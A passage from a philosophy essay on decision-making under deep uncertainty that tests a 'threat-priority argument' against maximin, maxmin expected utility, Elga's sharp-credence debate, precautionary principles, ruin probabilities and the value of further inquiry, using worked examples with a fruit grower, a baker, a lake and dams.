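| Maximin | 20 | 30 | Nets |
| Maxmin expected utility (hail 5 to 30 per cent) | 76 | 37 | Trees |
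| Hurwicz (α = 0.5) | 60 | 35 | Trees |
| Minimax regret (lower is better) | 10 | 60 | Trees |

With other numbers, the baker gets 190 loaves if she inspects her oven, and if she does not, she gets 200 if it works and none if it fails. If she thinks the chance of a failure is between 0 and 10 per cent, all four rules in the table favour protection, so she should inspect. If she thinks the chance is exactly 1 per cent, she should bake without inspecting. Missing probabilities can therefore give an agent a reason for more caution.

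The grower might also split her money. If her harvest changes in proportion to what she spends, minimax regret recommends putting a seventh of the money into nets, which keeps her harvest within about 8.6 tonnes of the best she could have achieved, whatever the weather. Maximin still recommends spending everything on nets. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, gives the general formula for such a split and defends it as a form of diversification. His example is a health planner choosing between two treatments without knowing which is better.

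Manski studies partial identification, in which data narrow a quantity to a range but not to a single number. In one of his examples, the records of three clinicians put a treatment's survival rate between 40 and 70 per cent, between 20 and 60, and between 50 and 100. If the true rate is the same for all three groups of patients, it must be between 50 and 60 per cent. The worst case is then 50 per cent, whereas the second clinician's records alone allowed a rate as low as 20. Manski concedes that when no option is at least as good as the others in every state, a planner can call her choice reasonable but not optimal. So none of the rules justifies the "must" in the threat-priority argument.

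### Trusting an estimate only in part

An agent may have a best estimate of the probabilities without fully trusting it. Suppose she trusts her estimate P except for a share ε (the Greek letter epsilon), which could be anything. Her set C then contains every assignment of the form

(1 − ε) × P + ε × Q

where Q can be any assignment of probabilities to the states on her list. An option's expected utility under this mixture is (1 − ε) times its expected utility under P, plus ε times its expected utility under Q. The P part is the same throughout the set. The Q part is lowest when Q makes the option's worst outcome certain. So

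worst-case value = (1 − ε) × (expected utility) + ε × (worst outcome).

The worst outcome gets an extra weight of ε and no more. A protective option therefore beats a productive one only if

ε × (improvement in the worst outcome) > (1 − ε) × (loss of expected utility).

If the grower's best estimate of hail is 10 per cent, she expects 92 tonnes from trees and 39 from nets. Nets improve the worst outcome by only 10 tonnes, so she should buy them only if ε is above about 84 per cent. The baker's best estimate of a failure is 1 per cent. An inspection lowers her expected output only from 198 loaves to 190 but raises the worst outcome from 0 to 190, so she should inspect if ε is above about 4 per cent. Even slight distrust of the best estimate can justify protection that prevents the worst outcome and barely reduces expected output.

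Manski uses the same arithmetic for missing data. Suppose a clinic follows up 90 of its 100 patients and 80 per cent of those have recovered. If nobody knows anything about the other ten, the recovery rate for all 100 is between 72 and 82 per cent. The lower number is 0.9 × 80 per cent plus 0.1 × 0. Manski notes that this method works only if the outcomes have known limits. If a missing value could be any number, the average could be any number too.

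The same is true of unlimited losses. If every option could lead to an unlimited loss, every option has a worst-case value of minus infinity for any ε above zero, and the agent has no basis for choosing between them.

### When nothing is excluded

The baker's inspection improved her worst outcome because her list contained no other danger that could ruin the bread. Suppose she adds a catch-all for unimagined disasters that could leave her with no loaves even after an inspection. Her worst outcome is now zero whether or not she inspects. The worst-case value is 198 × (1 − ε) if she starts baking and 190 × (1 − ε) if she inspects, so she should start baking for every ε below 1.

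If ε equals 1, she has no trusted estimate left and the rule becomes maximin. Both options then score zero. She could break the tie by comparing the second-worst outcomes, then the third-worst and so on, but that won't help if she thinks either option could lead to any outcome.

The threat-priority argument starts from the claim that an agent cannot rule anything out. Such an agent could not rule out ruin even after taking precautions, so maximin would give it no reason to take them. This is a serious problem for the argument. To favour protection, the agent must believe that protection would prevent some disasters or make them less likely. But then it knows something about the threats it faces, and it can ask how much that protection is worth.

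Manski admits that these rules cover only "known unknowns". They assume that the agent can list every state, and he writes that decision theory does not address possibilities nobody has thought of. The worst outcome in a maximin calculation is therefore the worst one the agent has thought of or allowed for with a catch-all.

### When every model may be wrong

Several dozen groups around the world run climate models, and nobody has found a way to identify the best one. A policy maker could apply maxmin expected utility to the whole collection, but that assumes one of the models is correct. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, study a decision maker who fears that none of them is. Such a person should choose the option with the highest value of

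min over p of [expected utility under p + penalty for p]

where p is any assignment of probabilities to the states, including assignments that no theory supports. The penalty is zero if p is one of the listed models and otherwise depends on how far p is from the nearest one. Orlando, in *When Models Are Wrong*, quotes Cerreia-Vioglio's comparison of the extra assignments to a safety belt. Nobody would use them for forecasting, but they reveal how much a decision depends on hidden errors in the models.

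In a common version of the rule, the penalty is a number λ (lambda) times a standard statistical measure of distance. A low λ means that the decision maker is very afraid of being wrong. With a single model q, the value of option a is

−λ × ln(Σ q(s) × e^(−u(a, s)/λ)).

If the grower's model gives hail a probability of 10 per cent, the rule yields these values:

| Fear that the model is wrong | Trees | Nets |
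|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 39 |
| Moderate (λ = 20) | 63.0 | 38.7 |
| Strong (λ = 5) | 31.5 | 37.5 |
| Extreme (λ close to 0) | close to 20 | close to 30 |

As an agent's fear that all her models are wrong grows, the rule changes from expected utility to maximin. If she has several models and does not have this fear, the rule is maxmin expected utility. The theory does not determine how afraid she should be.

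The rule also gives the grower no protection against an event that has zero probability in her model. With a single model, any assignment that gives weight to such an event receives an infinite penalty, so it never affects her choice. The rule is a sensible response to a forecast that may be wrong about hail, but if locusts are missing from it, she will not guard against them however low her λ is.

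### The job in Chicago

Harsanyi attacked maximin in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), a critique of John Rawls's theory of justice. He imagines someone in New York who can have a dull, badly paid job there or a much better one in Chicago, but has to take a flight that might crash to get the better job. Maximin compares only the worst outcome of each choice, and death is worse than a dull job, so it requires him to stay, however safe flying is. Harsanyi adds that anyone who took the rule seriously could never cross a street.

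Rawls did not propose maximin for everyday choices, and the philosopher Stephen Gardiner later set out conditions under which it is reasonable. A traveller can also apply maxmin expected utility, using what he knows about air safety. If he thinks the chance of a crash is at most one in a million, the lowest expected utility of choosing Chicago is almost as high as if the flight were perfectly safe.

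Harsanyi's example also depends on leaving out the dangers of New York. A man who stays there may be killed by a taxi. Once he allows for this, the worst outcome in either city is death, and maximin no longer gives him a reason to stay. Maximin ignores how likely the outcomes are, so he can't use it to defend staying on the ground that he is less likely to die if he doesn't fly.

### Should credences be exact?

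Some philosophers think that rational agents have no use for these rules, because their credences should always be exact. Elga (2010) defends exact credences in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, but begins with an apparent counterexample. A stranger takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a smaller tube of toothpaste out of a bag. A credence of exactly 54 per cent that the next item will be toothpaste seems absurd, and a range such as 10 to 80 per cent seems more reasonable.

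Elga's argument against ranges uses two bets on some claim H, such as that it will rain tomorrow. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. The agent knows that she will be offered both, one after the other, and that her opinion about H will not change in between. Taking both guarantees her a $5 gain, so it would be foolish to refuse both.

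Anyone with an exact credence avoids this mistake, since A is attractive below 60 per cent and B above 40 per cent, so at least one is always attractive. But someone whose credence ranges from 10 to 80 per cent may regard each bet as optional, and so may refuse both. She could follow a stricter rule and bet as if her credence were 45 per cent, the middle of her range. Elga replies that if her evidence can determine exactly how she should bet, there is little reason to object to an exact credence.

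Other proposed solutions try to connect the two choices. On one, refusing A narrows her credence in H to between 60 and 80 per cent, so she then wants B. Elga objects that acting in a certain way is not evidence, since putting on a poncho should not make anyone more confident that it will rain. On another, she refuses A while planning to take B. Elga sees no reason why the plan should bind her, because if she cares only about money, B offers her the same prospects whether or not she has refused A.

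This argument does not refute maxmin expected utility, as Elga acknowledged in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012). A woman who follows the rule and looks ahead can see that if she takes A, she will also want B, because the pair guarantees $5. If she refuses A, she will refuse B too and gain nothing. She therefore takes both bets.

Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that agents with inexact credences can make reasonable series of choices. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also denies that Elga has established his case. The philosopher Jennifer Carr takes a middle position. According to *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance* (2022), she holds that exact credences are permissible even when the evidence is imprecise.

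The dispute matters to people who worry about unawareness. In a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, a reader says he agrees with Elga and so isn't concerned by arguments like DiGiovanni's. Exact credences would remove the ranges DiGiovanni relies on. But Elga doesn't claim that the evidence always supports only one number. Two agents could give an unknown catastrophe very different exact credences, and his argument would not show that either was irrational. It therefore can't show that an agent must give unknown threats enough weight to put them first.

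### Paying not to know

Elga's errata also mention a drawback of maxmin expected utility: an agent who follows it will sometimes pay to avoid relevant information. For example, suppose a woman holds a ticket that pays $100 if the ball drawn from Ellsberg's urn is yellow, and she may add either red or black as a second winning colour. If she chooses before the draw, she adds black, because "black or yellow" has a two-in-three chance of winning and is worth about $67.

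Now suppose she chooses after the draw, once somebody has told her whether the ball is yellow. If it is yellow, she has won. Otherwise, she has to guess between red and black. There may be no black balls, so black is worth $0 at worst. Red is worth at least $33, since there are 30 red balls and at most 60 black ones. She therefore adds red, although before the draw she would have added black.

If she foresees this, she knows waiting will leave her with "red or yellow", worth only about $33 at worst. She would pay up to $33 to choose before learning anything. She could instead plan to add black and stick to that plan, but Elga and Gustafsson both reject such solutions. Some economists restrict the sets of probabilities an agent may use to prevent such reversals, but in this example the restriction would also rule out the usual choices from the urn. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues avoid the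 issue in their example by letting an investor commit to a whole plan at the start.

This counts against using worst-case reasoning to justify an endless search for threats. The search requires an agent to keep looking for new information about what might go wrong, but a worst-case rule can give the agent a reason to accept a loss to avoid that information.

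## Do precautionary principles tell an agent to put threats first?

Few governments use maximin to write laws, but many have signed treaties that contain a precautionary principle. Such a principle calls for action against a serious possible harm before anyone has established that the harm will occur. The idea became popular because waiting for proof had often led to harm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos, whose link with lung disease was often proven too late to prevent severe damage.

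A defender of the threat-priority argument could cite these treaties as evidence that sensible people already accept its conclusion. Whether the treaties show this depends on what they require.

### The Rio and Wingspread texts

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. Under it, when the environment faces "threats of serious or irreversible damage", states may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" as grounds for delaying cost-effective measures to protect it.

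In January 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others agreed on a stronger version at Wingspread, the headquarters of an American foundation. Their statement, given in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens human health or the environment, "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". The group also wanted those who propose an activity to bear the burden of proof, and decision-makers to consider every alternative, including no action.

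The Rio text only removes one excuse for delay. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, point out that someone who takes no precautions still complies with it, as long as she does not cite scientific uncertainty as her reason. A factory owner who refuses to fit a filter because she dislikes how it looks does not break the rule. The Wingspread text does require action, but Turner and Hartzell complain that it does not specify who must pay, what counts as a threat or how much precaution is too much. It also gives no guidance when a measure that protects human health would damage the environment.

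According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is a misconception that shifting the burden of proof would ban everything. A manufacturer would have to show to a certain standard that a product is safe, instead of critics having to show that it is harmful. Nobody can prove that a product has no unknown dangers, so any standard that a manufacturer can meet will let some through.

Both texts also aim to protect human health and the environment. Someone who cares about future generations may have good reason to accept them, but that reason doesn't apply to a machine that cares only about cups. The threat-priority argument was supposed to apply to both agents.

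### When a bare possibility is enough

The philosopher Neil Manson argued in 2002 that every precautionary principle has three parts. A harm condition describes the damage, a knowledge condition sets how much anyone must know about the link between an activity and that damage, and a remedy states what to do. Changing any of them produces a different principle.

| Version | Harm condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
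|---|---|---|---|
| Rio | Serious or irreversible damage | A threat, without full certainty | Do not use uncertainty to delay cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread | Any harm to health or the environment | A threat, even if some causes are unproven | Take precautionary measures |
| Catastrophe principle | Catastrophe | Bare possibility | Take measures to avoid it |

Manson's "catastrophe principle" is the version of the precautionary principle with the weakest possible knowledge condition. It comes closest to the threat-priority argument, because an agent can never rule out an unknown catastrophe.

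A case described by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson shows what goes wrong. A lake seems to be dying, and nobody fully understands why. People could add iron acetate to the water, which would do some harm to animals that drink it. Some scientists think that the iron would save the lake, others that the lake will recover anyway, and others that it will die whatever anyone does. If the death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to animals as −5, the possible results are:

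| | Iron saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Suppose a rule forbids any option that could end with a dead lake. Adding iron could end that way and so could doing nothing, so the rule forbids both. The philosopher Martin Peterson formulated a rule of this kind in 2003, which removes every option that has a chance above zero of an outcome worse than some limit. If the limit is −10, his rule removes both options in this example.

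The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made this objection famous in *Laws of Fear* (2005). *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) quotes his claim that the principle threatens to paralyse people by "forbidding regulation, inaction, and every step in between".

Manson's objection to the catastrophe principle resembles the many-gods objection to Pascal's wager, since for all anyone knows, a precaution may itself cause a catastrophe. The problem is worse when nobody has described the threat. People worried about the lake can at least collect evidence about iron, but someone who fears "some unimagined catastrophe" cannot rule it out for any option. The catastrophe principle would even forbid her to search for threats, since the search might lead to disaster.

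People who agree on caution can also disagree about what it requires. For the lake, maximin recommends doing nothing, because the worst outcome is then −12 rather than −17, and Hansson regards this as the precautionary choice. Minimax regret recommends adding iron, because its largest regret is 5, compared with 7 for doing nothing. In 1993, Chisholm and Clarke defended minimax regret as better suited to precaution because it gives some weight to the benefits an agent gives up.

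### Is the principle incoherent?

In 2006 Peterson published a proof that precautionary principles are incoherent, meaning that they contradict other conditions on rational choice. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, restates the proof and extends it. An invented choice between three dams shows how it works:

| | Excellent harvests | Poor harvests | Dam collapses and destroys the town |
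|---|---|---|---|
| Dam A | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| Dam B | 89% | 10% | 1% |
| Dam C | 88% | 10% | 2% |

Under Peterson's simplest version of the principle, an agent must prefer the option less likely to be fatal and be indifferent between options equally likely to be fatal. The town must then be indifferent between A and B. But B is A with the chances of excellent and poor harvests swapped, which makes a poor harvest less likely. Under Peterson's covariance condition, it is better for a bad outcome to be less likely, other things being equal, so B must be better than A. No agent can satisfy both requirements. Peterson also assumed a form of dominance and a complete ranking of all the options, but Stewart shows that the contradiction remains without these assumptions.

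A defender can avoid this problem by dropping the demand for indifference, which was never an important part of precaution. Peterson's weakest version drops it, and forbids the option that is more likely to be fatal only if the fatal outcomes are equally bad, neither is negligibly unlikely, and one is sufficiently more likely than the other. If a difference of one percentage point is enough, the town is forbidden to choose C over A, however much better the harvests under C would be. This conflicts with Peterson's Archimedean condition, under which some decrease in the chance of a fatal outcome, large enough to matter, exactly makes up for a worse mix of the other outcomes.

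Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, rejects the proof. In his view, the Archimedean condition assumes that people can compare fatal outcomes with all others, which supporters of the principle deny. They may think that no amount of grain could make up for a drowned town. He also argues that the principle is most useful when people cannot compare the outcomes or have defined them poorly, and that Peterson's assumptions exclude such cases.

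Stewart replies with a much weaker condition. It requires only one pair of options in which an agent may choose the one with the sufficiently higher chance of catastrophe. The agent doesn't have to find the two options equally good or even be able to compare them. This condition is hard to deny, but the contradiction follows almost immediately, since the principle forbids every such choice. The proof therefore shows what accepting this version of the principle commits someone to, which is refusing every trade of this kind, rather than exposing a hidden confusion in the principle. People can disagree about whether that commitment is too demanding.

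Stefánsson notes in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (2019) that unless a precautionary principle exempts small risks, even the slightest increase in the risk of catastrophe could outweigh any benefit. But he argues that each of two kinds of exemption breaks a condition that a good rule should satisfy. For example, suppose that engineers offer ten changes to Dam A, each of which improves the harvests a great deal and raises the chance of collapse by a tenth of a percentage point. The principle permits each change because the added risk is small, but it forbids choosing the final dam over the original.

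None of these versions helps with an unimagined threat, because each requires the agent to judge which option makes a catastrophe more likely. Stewart accepts that the list of outcomes may be provisional and vague, but doubts that the principle has any interesting use without such a list.

### Conditions for using maximin

Stephen Gardiner, whose defence of maximin came up in connection with the job in Chicago, takes a more modest approach. Drawing on Rawls, he proposed in 2006 that an agent may use the rule when four conditions hold:

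- She has no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- She cares relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes she considers are realistic.

Gardiner's everyday example is buying insurance, and he thinks the conditions also fit climate change. The man offered a job in Chicago does not meet them, because he has good evidence about air safety and cares a lot about the better job. A baker who wants as many loaves as possible does not meet them either, because she values every loaf above the minimum as much as the ones below it. A rule with these conditions therefore cannot oblige every agent to put threats first.

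An unimagined threat easily meets the condition about probabilities, but nobody can judge whether an outcome is realistic without some description of it. A defender could fairly reply that past surprises make it realistic to expect *some* unimagined catastrophe. But the condition about gains would still not be met, because it assumes that maximin guarantees an acceptable minimum, and no option can guarantee one against a danger that might take any form.

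The bioethicist David Resnik drops maximin and recommends reasonable measures against threats that are plausible and serious. He counts a threat as plausible if there are scientific arguments for it, for example from precedent or analogy, even if it is very improbable. Precedent may make it plausible that unknown dangers exist. But Resnik also expects a reasonable measure to be effective and proportionate to the threat, and nobody can judge either without a description of the threat.

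### Making the precaution fit the threat

The philosopher Daniel Steel starts from the idea behind the Rio text, that uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction against serious threats. He adds proportionality, which consists of consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that a version of the principle must not both recommend a precaution and recommend against it. Efficiency means choosing the least costly precaution that passes this test. To find the right version, an agent first sets a safety target and then looks for the least demanding knowledge condition that still gives consistent advice.

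For the lake, the mere possibility of harm is too weak a standard, because it counts against both adding iron and doing nothing. Suppose people require credible evidence instead, and tests on similar lakes show that iron saves them without causing comparable harm. The principle then recommends adding iron and no longer counts against it. If half the dose works just as well and costs less, efficiency requires the smaller dose.

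Steel's test answers the threat-priority argument. Since any precaution might cause an unimagined catastrophe, a principle that responds to unimagined threats will recommend against its own precautions. A consistent principle has to require more evidence, so a threat that nobody has imagined can never trigger it. Steel's approach still allows an agent to store food or save money against a range of known dangers, which may protect her against some she hasn't thought of.

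### Catastrophes that outrank everything else

Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches represent precaution with lexical utilities. In a simple version, each option gets one score for catastrophe and another for everything else. The agent compares the second scores only if the options tie on the first, much as alphabetical order depends on the second letters of two words only if their first letters match.

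This ranks Dam B above Dam A, because both have the same chance of collapse and B has better harvests. It therefore satisfies the covariance condition. Dam C comes last because no harvest, however good, can make up for its extra risk. An agent who ranks the dams this way gives up the Archimedean condition, but her preferences can still be consistent.

Lexical utilities come closer to putting threats first than the other repairs. But two real options almost never carry exactly the same risk of catastrophe, so the town would have to accept terrible harvests forever if that lowered the chance of collapse by even one in a trillion. If it also cared about unimagined catastrophes, it would have to act on the faintest evidence that something made them less likely, and it would have no guidance where it had no evidence.

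More importantly, lexical utilities describe what an agent values. A town may value its survival above everything else, but a baker who cares only about loaves has no separate class of outcomes that takes priority over the rest, and rationality doesn't require her to create one.

Stewart considers another way to combine caution with trade-offs, applying them one after the other. An agent who begins with trade-offs keeps every option that has the highest expected utility under at least one reasonable assignment of probabilities, a test that the philosopher Isaac Levi proposed. She considers threats second, using caution only to choose among the options that are left. If the baker puts the chance of her oven failing between 0 and 10 per cent, baking straight away is best at the low end of the range and inspecting first is best at the high end, so both options pass the test and she can use caution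 to choose the inspection. The fruit grower who puts the chance of hail between 5 and 30 per cent does better with trees throughout her range, so trees are the only option left and she doesn't need caution to decide.

### Margins of safety

Sunstein criticised the general precautionary principle but accepted a narrower one for catastrophes. As Druzin and colleagues describe it, his anti-catastrophe principle applies when people cannot assign a probability to a potentially catastrophic risk. Regulators then need less evidence than usual and should leave a large margin of safety, but they should also choose the least costly means of achieving their ends. They cannot find the cheapest way to prevent an unimagined catastrophe if they don't know of any way to prevent it, even though such a catastrophe may seem to qualify because it has no clear probability.

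Some authors treat precaution as a rule about evidence. The philosopher Hans Jonas wrote that people should pay more heed to prophecies of doom than to prophecies of bliss, though Turner and Hartzell note that he did not specify how much more. Critics object that discounting good news in this way distorts people's beliefs. Peterson and others answer that regulators have different aims from scientists and may reasonably prefer false alarms to missed dangers, just as a computer user may accept antivirus software that blocks a few harmless programs if it catches more harmful ones.

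To leave a margin of safety, toxicologists take a dose that proved acceptable in animal experiments and usually divide it by 100 to set the limit for people. This gives some protection if humans react in ways that animals do not, and nobody has to list those ways in advance. It is a sensible precaution against something partly unknown. But toxicologists know which chemical they are worried about and have reason to think that less of it is safer. They also divide by 100 only once, even though some risk remains.

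### Repeated risks of ruin

Small risks become more serious when an agent takes them again and again. Nassim Nicholas Taleb and several co-authors based a version of the precautionary principle on this point in 2014, which they applied to genetically modified crops. If an activity has a probability p of causing ruin each year, and the years are independent, the chance of surviving n years is (1 − p)^n. The chance of ruin at some point is therefore

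1 − (1 − p)^n.

A 0.1 per cent annual risk of ruin grows to about 9.5 per cent over a century and 63 per cent over 1,000 years. If the activity never stops, ruin becomes almost certain. An agent that dismisses the risk every year because it is small makes the same mistake as one that ignores 100,000 small threats one at a time. This argument is strong and doesn't depend on infinite losses.

However, the argument assumes that the risk stays the same. If the risk starts at 0.1 per cent and is 1 per cent smaller each year than the year before, the total risk never rises above about 9.5 per cent, no matter how many years pass. The argument therefore supports reducing such risks over time, but it does not show that an agent may never accept one.

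The formula also leaves out the risk of abstaining. Suppose a new crop carries a 0.1 per cent annual risk of ruin but would remove a 0.2 per cent annual risk of an equally bad famine. Over 1,000 years, the chance of ruin is about 86 per cent without the crop and about 63 per cent with it, so refusing the crop is more dangerous than planting it.

Taleb and his co-authors reserve their principle for harms that could spread through a whole system. LSE's *Risky Business* similarly limits the principle to catastrophes. Being hit by a car while crossing the road is very bad for the person but not a catastrophe, so the principle does not tell her to stay at home. This restriction avoids Harsanyi's objection that cautious people could never cross a street, but it also means that the principle does not apply to most threats.

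A defender of the threat-priority argument could apply the formula to unknown threats, which will almost certainly ruin an agent eventually if their annual probability never falls towards zero. But the same is true after any precaution that leaves a constant annual risk, p. The agent can still lengthen its expected survival time, which is 1/p years, by reducing p.

Suppose an agent produces 100 units a year and faces a 0.1 per cent annual risk of ruin. It can expect to last 1,000 years and produce 100,000 units. If spending 10 units a year on protection would halve the risk, it could expect to produce 90 × 2,000 = 180,000 units, so it should spend them. If halving the risk again would take another 60 units a year, it could expect only 30 × 4,000 = 120,000, so it should not. Even an agent that is sure to be ruined eventually therefore has to weigh a lower risk against the output it gives up.

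### A duty to regulate AI

Druzin and colleagues argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction. They combine the human right to life with precaution, which they regard as a general principle of international law that extends beyond the environment. They cite a 2011 advisory opinion in which the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that states must take care where there are "plausible indications of potential risks". They believe that the warnings of many AI experts meet the Rio text's standard of serious or irreversible damage, even though other experts disagree.

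Lawyers can dispute this. On a weaker reading, which Druzin and colleagues also discuss, the principle allows states to regulate but does not require it. They cite a 2006 finding by a World Trade Organization panel that no international court had yet authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general international law. In 2010, the International Court of Justice held that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof under the treaty before it.

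Druzin and colleagues go too far when they propose keeping AI products off the market until people fully understand the potential adverse effects. Nobody can show that they have thought of every effect of a product, so this standard would exclude every product. But their main argument doesn't depend on this standard. It concerns a danger that experts have described, the loss of control over powerful AI systems, and states can take specific measures against it, such as requiring safety tests.

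They also cite a Californian bill, vetoed by the governor in 2024, that was meant to cover AI models so advanced that they are "not yet known to exist". The bill listed the harms it was supposed to prevent, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from certain conduct by an AI model, so it was not a law against unknown threats.

### Which side of the threshold?

A knowledge condition can fail even when people know what they are worried about. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (McClelland, 2026) discusses AI systems that might be sentient, meaning able to have experiences that feel good or bad. Jonathan Birch and other philosophers recommend precautions that impose little burden for any system whose chance of sentience is above some threshold. McClelland objects that people often cannot tell whether a system is above the threshold, because any estimate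 will have a large margin of error. Researchers disagree about which signs of consciousness matter and whether they apply to machines.

Suppose the threshold is 10 per cent and estimates for one system run from 1 to 40 per cent. If regulators use the highest estimate, a great many systems will qualify, and the rule will start to resemble the catastrophe principle. Very few will qualify if they use the lowest, although the principle was supposed to help people when the evidence is poor. Turner and Hartzell describe the same problem for environmental threats, where a demanding knowledge condition makes the principle useless in the uncertain cases it was designed for. Regulators could choose a number in the middle, but McClelland would say they have little reason to trust it.

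His own solution is to ask whether a system has states that would feel good or bad *if* it were conscious, and to avoid building systems that have them. He thinks ordinary research can make progress on this question, but he expects little progress on consciousness itself. He admits that the policy could have serious drawbacks if advanced AI turns out to need such states. Still, it gives researchers something definite to investigate, unlike a worry about a threat that nobody has imagined.

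## When may an agent stop looking for threats?

Researchers can spend any amount of time on even a definite question, because they can always run one more test. The problem is worse under the threat-priority argument, which requires an agent to find threats as well as remove them. An agent can remove a known threat and turn to something else, but it can't prove by searching that no threats remain.

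In *The Black Hole Challenge*, the philosopher Christian Munthe (2019) accepts that people should take precautions against terrible but poorly understood dangers. But he worries that the usual reasons for doing so seem to justify giving up everything else, so he looks for a reason to stop before that point.

### The black hole challenge

Someone who has to decide without knowing all the relevant facts faces what Munthe calls a knowledge gap. She can decide anyway, or wait and try to narrow the gap. If she waits, she also has to choose how much time and money to spend on this.

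Institutions often use a rule to decide when to stop looking. A drug regulator asks for certain kinds of trial and then decides, even though another trial would provide more evidence. Nobody can prove that these trials provide exactly the right amount of evidence, but at some point patients need an answer more than extra certainty.

Munthe thinks this solution fails when the possible harm is "ultimate", meaning that it would destroy everything or almost everything of value. Hardly anything seems more important than being sure about such a harm, so no amount of inquiry into it seems too much. He compares each such risk to a black hole that pulls in all the resources people could have used for something else.

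Guarding against a risk means giving up other things. Suppose a company develops a crop that needs less pesticide but may have unknown effects on wildlife. Studying the crop for five years costs money and may create new dangers, and farmers go on spraying in the meantime. Daniel Steel's requirement to choose the precaution that involves the least sacrifice doesn't limit the total sacrifice, because it leaves open how much safety people should aim for. If they aim for complete certainty, even the
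 precaution that involves the least sacrifice may take everything they have.

### Häggström's replies

The dispute began in 2015, when Munthe asked on his blog, Philosophical Comment, why people who worry about existential risks are not all attending mass. He had in mind the argument that people have good reason to spend a lot on a technology because it might prevent an extremely bad catastrophe. Like Pascal's wager, this argument relies on the mere possibility of a huge outcome and of influencing it. It also leaves out the likelihood that people will waste money they could have used to reduce poverty. Munthe wrote that anyone impressed by the argument should be equally impressed by Pascal's.

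In his book *Here Be Dragons* (2016), the mathematician Olle Häggström began his answer with the many-gods objection to Pascal's wager. Munthe replies that possible ultimate harms are just as numerous as possible gods. Either the argument for existential risks supports no particular action, or the agent should put all her resources into the first threat she happens to think of. But then she should also walk into the first church she passes and stay there praying. Comparing all the options won't help her, since each seems to justify spending everything she has, leaving nothing for the others.

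Munthe's reply works for threats that are bare possibilities, but it is less convincing for asteroids and pandemics. Worshipping one god may anger another, but a telescope that looks for asteroids doesn't make a pandemic more likely. Asteroid detection and pandemic prevention both need money, but people can divide money between them.

Häggström also argued that there is better evidence for existential risks than for hell. Munthe objects that this argument needs a threshold for sufficient evidence, and that any such threshold looks as arbitrary as one for ignoring small probabilities. Ignoring a danger because it is uncertain also conflicts with the original reason for concern, that the harm would be great enough to matter even if very uncertain. To choose a standard of evidence, people must first decide how much effort to spend clarifying vague dangers, which is the question they started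 with.

According to Debunking Denialism's *Harbingers of Doom* (2016), a hostile review of Häggström's book, he adds that an unknown probability need not be low. The review objects that Pascal also treated the probability of God's existence as unknown. It is right about Pascal, but Häggström still has a point, because an unknown probability might turn out to be 5 per cent, which would give people good reason to act without appealing to enormous stakes. His point helps an agent decide whether to act only if research can distinguish 5 per cent from one in a trillion.

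Finally, Häggström described himself and his allies as modest, wanting only a moderate amount of research. Munthe doubts that this is true of Bostrom, who has called for making existential risk a global priority. In one of Bostrom's estimates, reported in the review, at least 10^16 future lives are at stake, so lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point is worth 100 million lives. Even if the others are as modest as Häggström believes, Munthe asks what justifies their modesty, because stakes of that size seem to demand far more than moderate research.

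In a thought experiment in Häggström's book, the president of the United States learns of a one in a million chance that a lunatic in Germany will set off a doomsday weapon. The president could prevent this by bombing the country and killing everyone in it. With 10^16 lives at stake, the expected loss is 10 billion lives, more than 100 times the population of Germany, but Häggström says that the president must not do it. He therefore accepts a limit on precaution that does not depend on the stakes. But the limit is on what people may do to others, and a government can't use it to decide how many telescopes to buy.

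### What a search is worth

Decision theorists have a standard way to limit inquiry, which is to ask how much the answer would improve the agent's choice. Suppose an agent gives a threat a credence of 1 per cent. The threat would cost it 1,000 units, and a countermeasure that costs 50 units would prevent the loss completely. Doing nothing has an expected cost of

0.01 × 1,000 = 10

so the agent should not buy the countermeasure. Now suppose it can first run a perfect test. There is a 1 per cent chance that the test will reveal a real threat, in which case the agent pays 50, and otherwise it pays nothing. Its expected cost falls to

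0.01 × 50 = 0.5.

The test saves 9.5 units, so the agent should give up at most 9.5 units to run it. No other investigation of whether the threat is real can be worth more, because none can be more accurate than a perfect test.

A real test would be worth less. Suppose it raises an alarm for 90 per cent of real threats and also, by mistake, in 5 per cent of cases where there is no threat. It is worth about 6.1 units. The result also changes how much it makes sense to pay for further inquiry:

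| | Credence in the threat | Best choice for now | Most that a perfect test is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 1% | Do nothing | 9.5 |
| After no alarm | about 0.1% | Do nothing | about 1 |
| After an alarm | about 15% | Buy the countermeasure | about 42 |

If there is no alarm, the agent should stop unless it can get more information for very little. If there is an alarm, it has more reason to keep looking, since it may be about to spend 50 units on a countermeasure it doesn't need. But a test that raised a false alarm in 30 per cent of cases would be worthless, because the agent would do nothing whatever the result. An alarm would raise its credence in the threat only to about 3 per cent, and the countermeasure is not worth using below 5 per cent.

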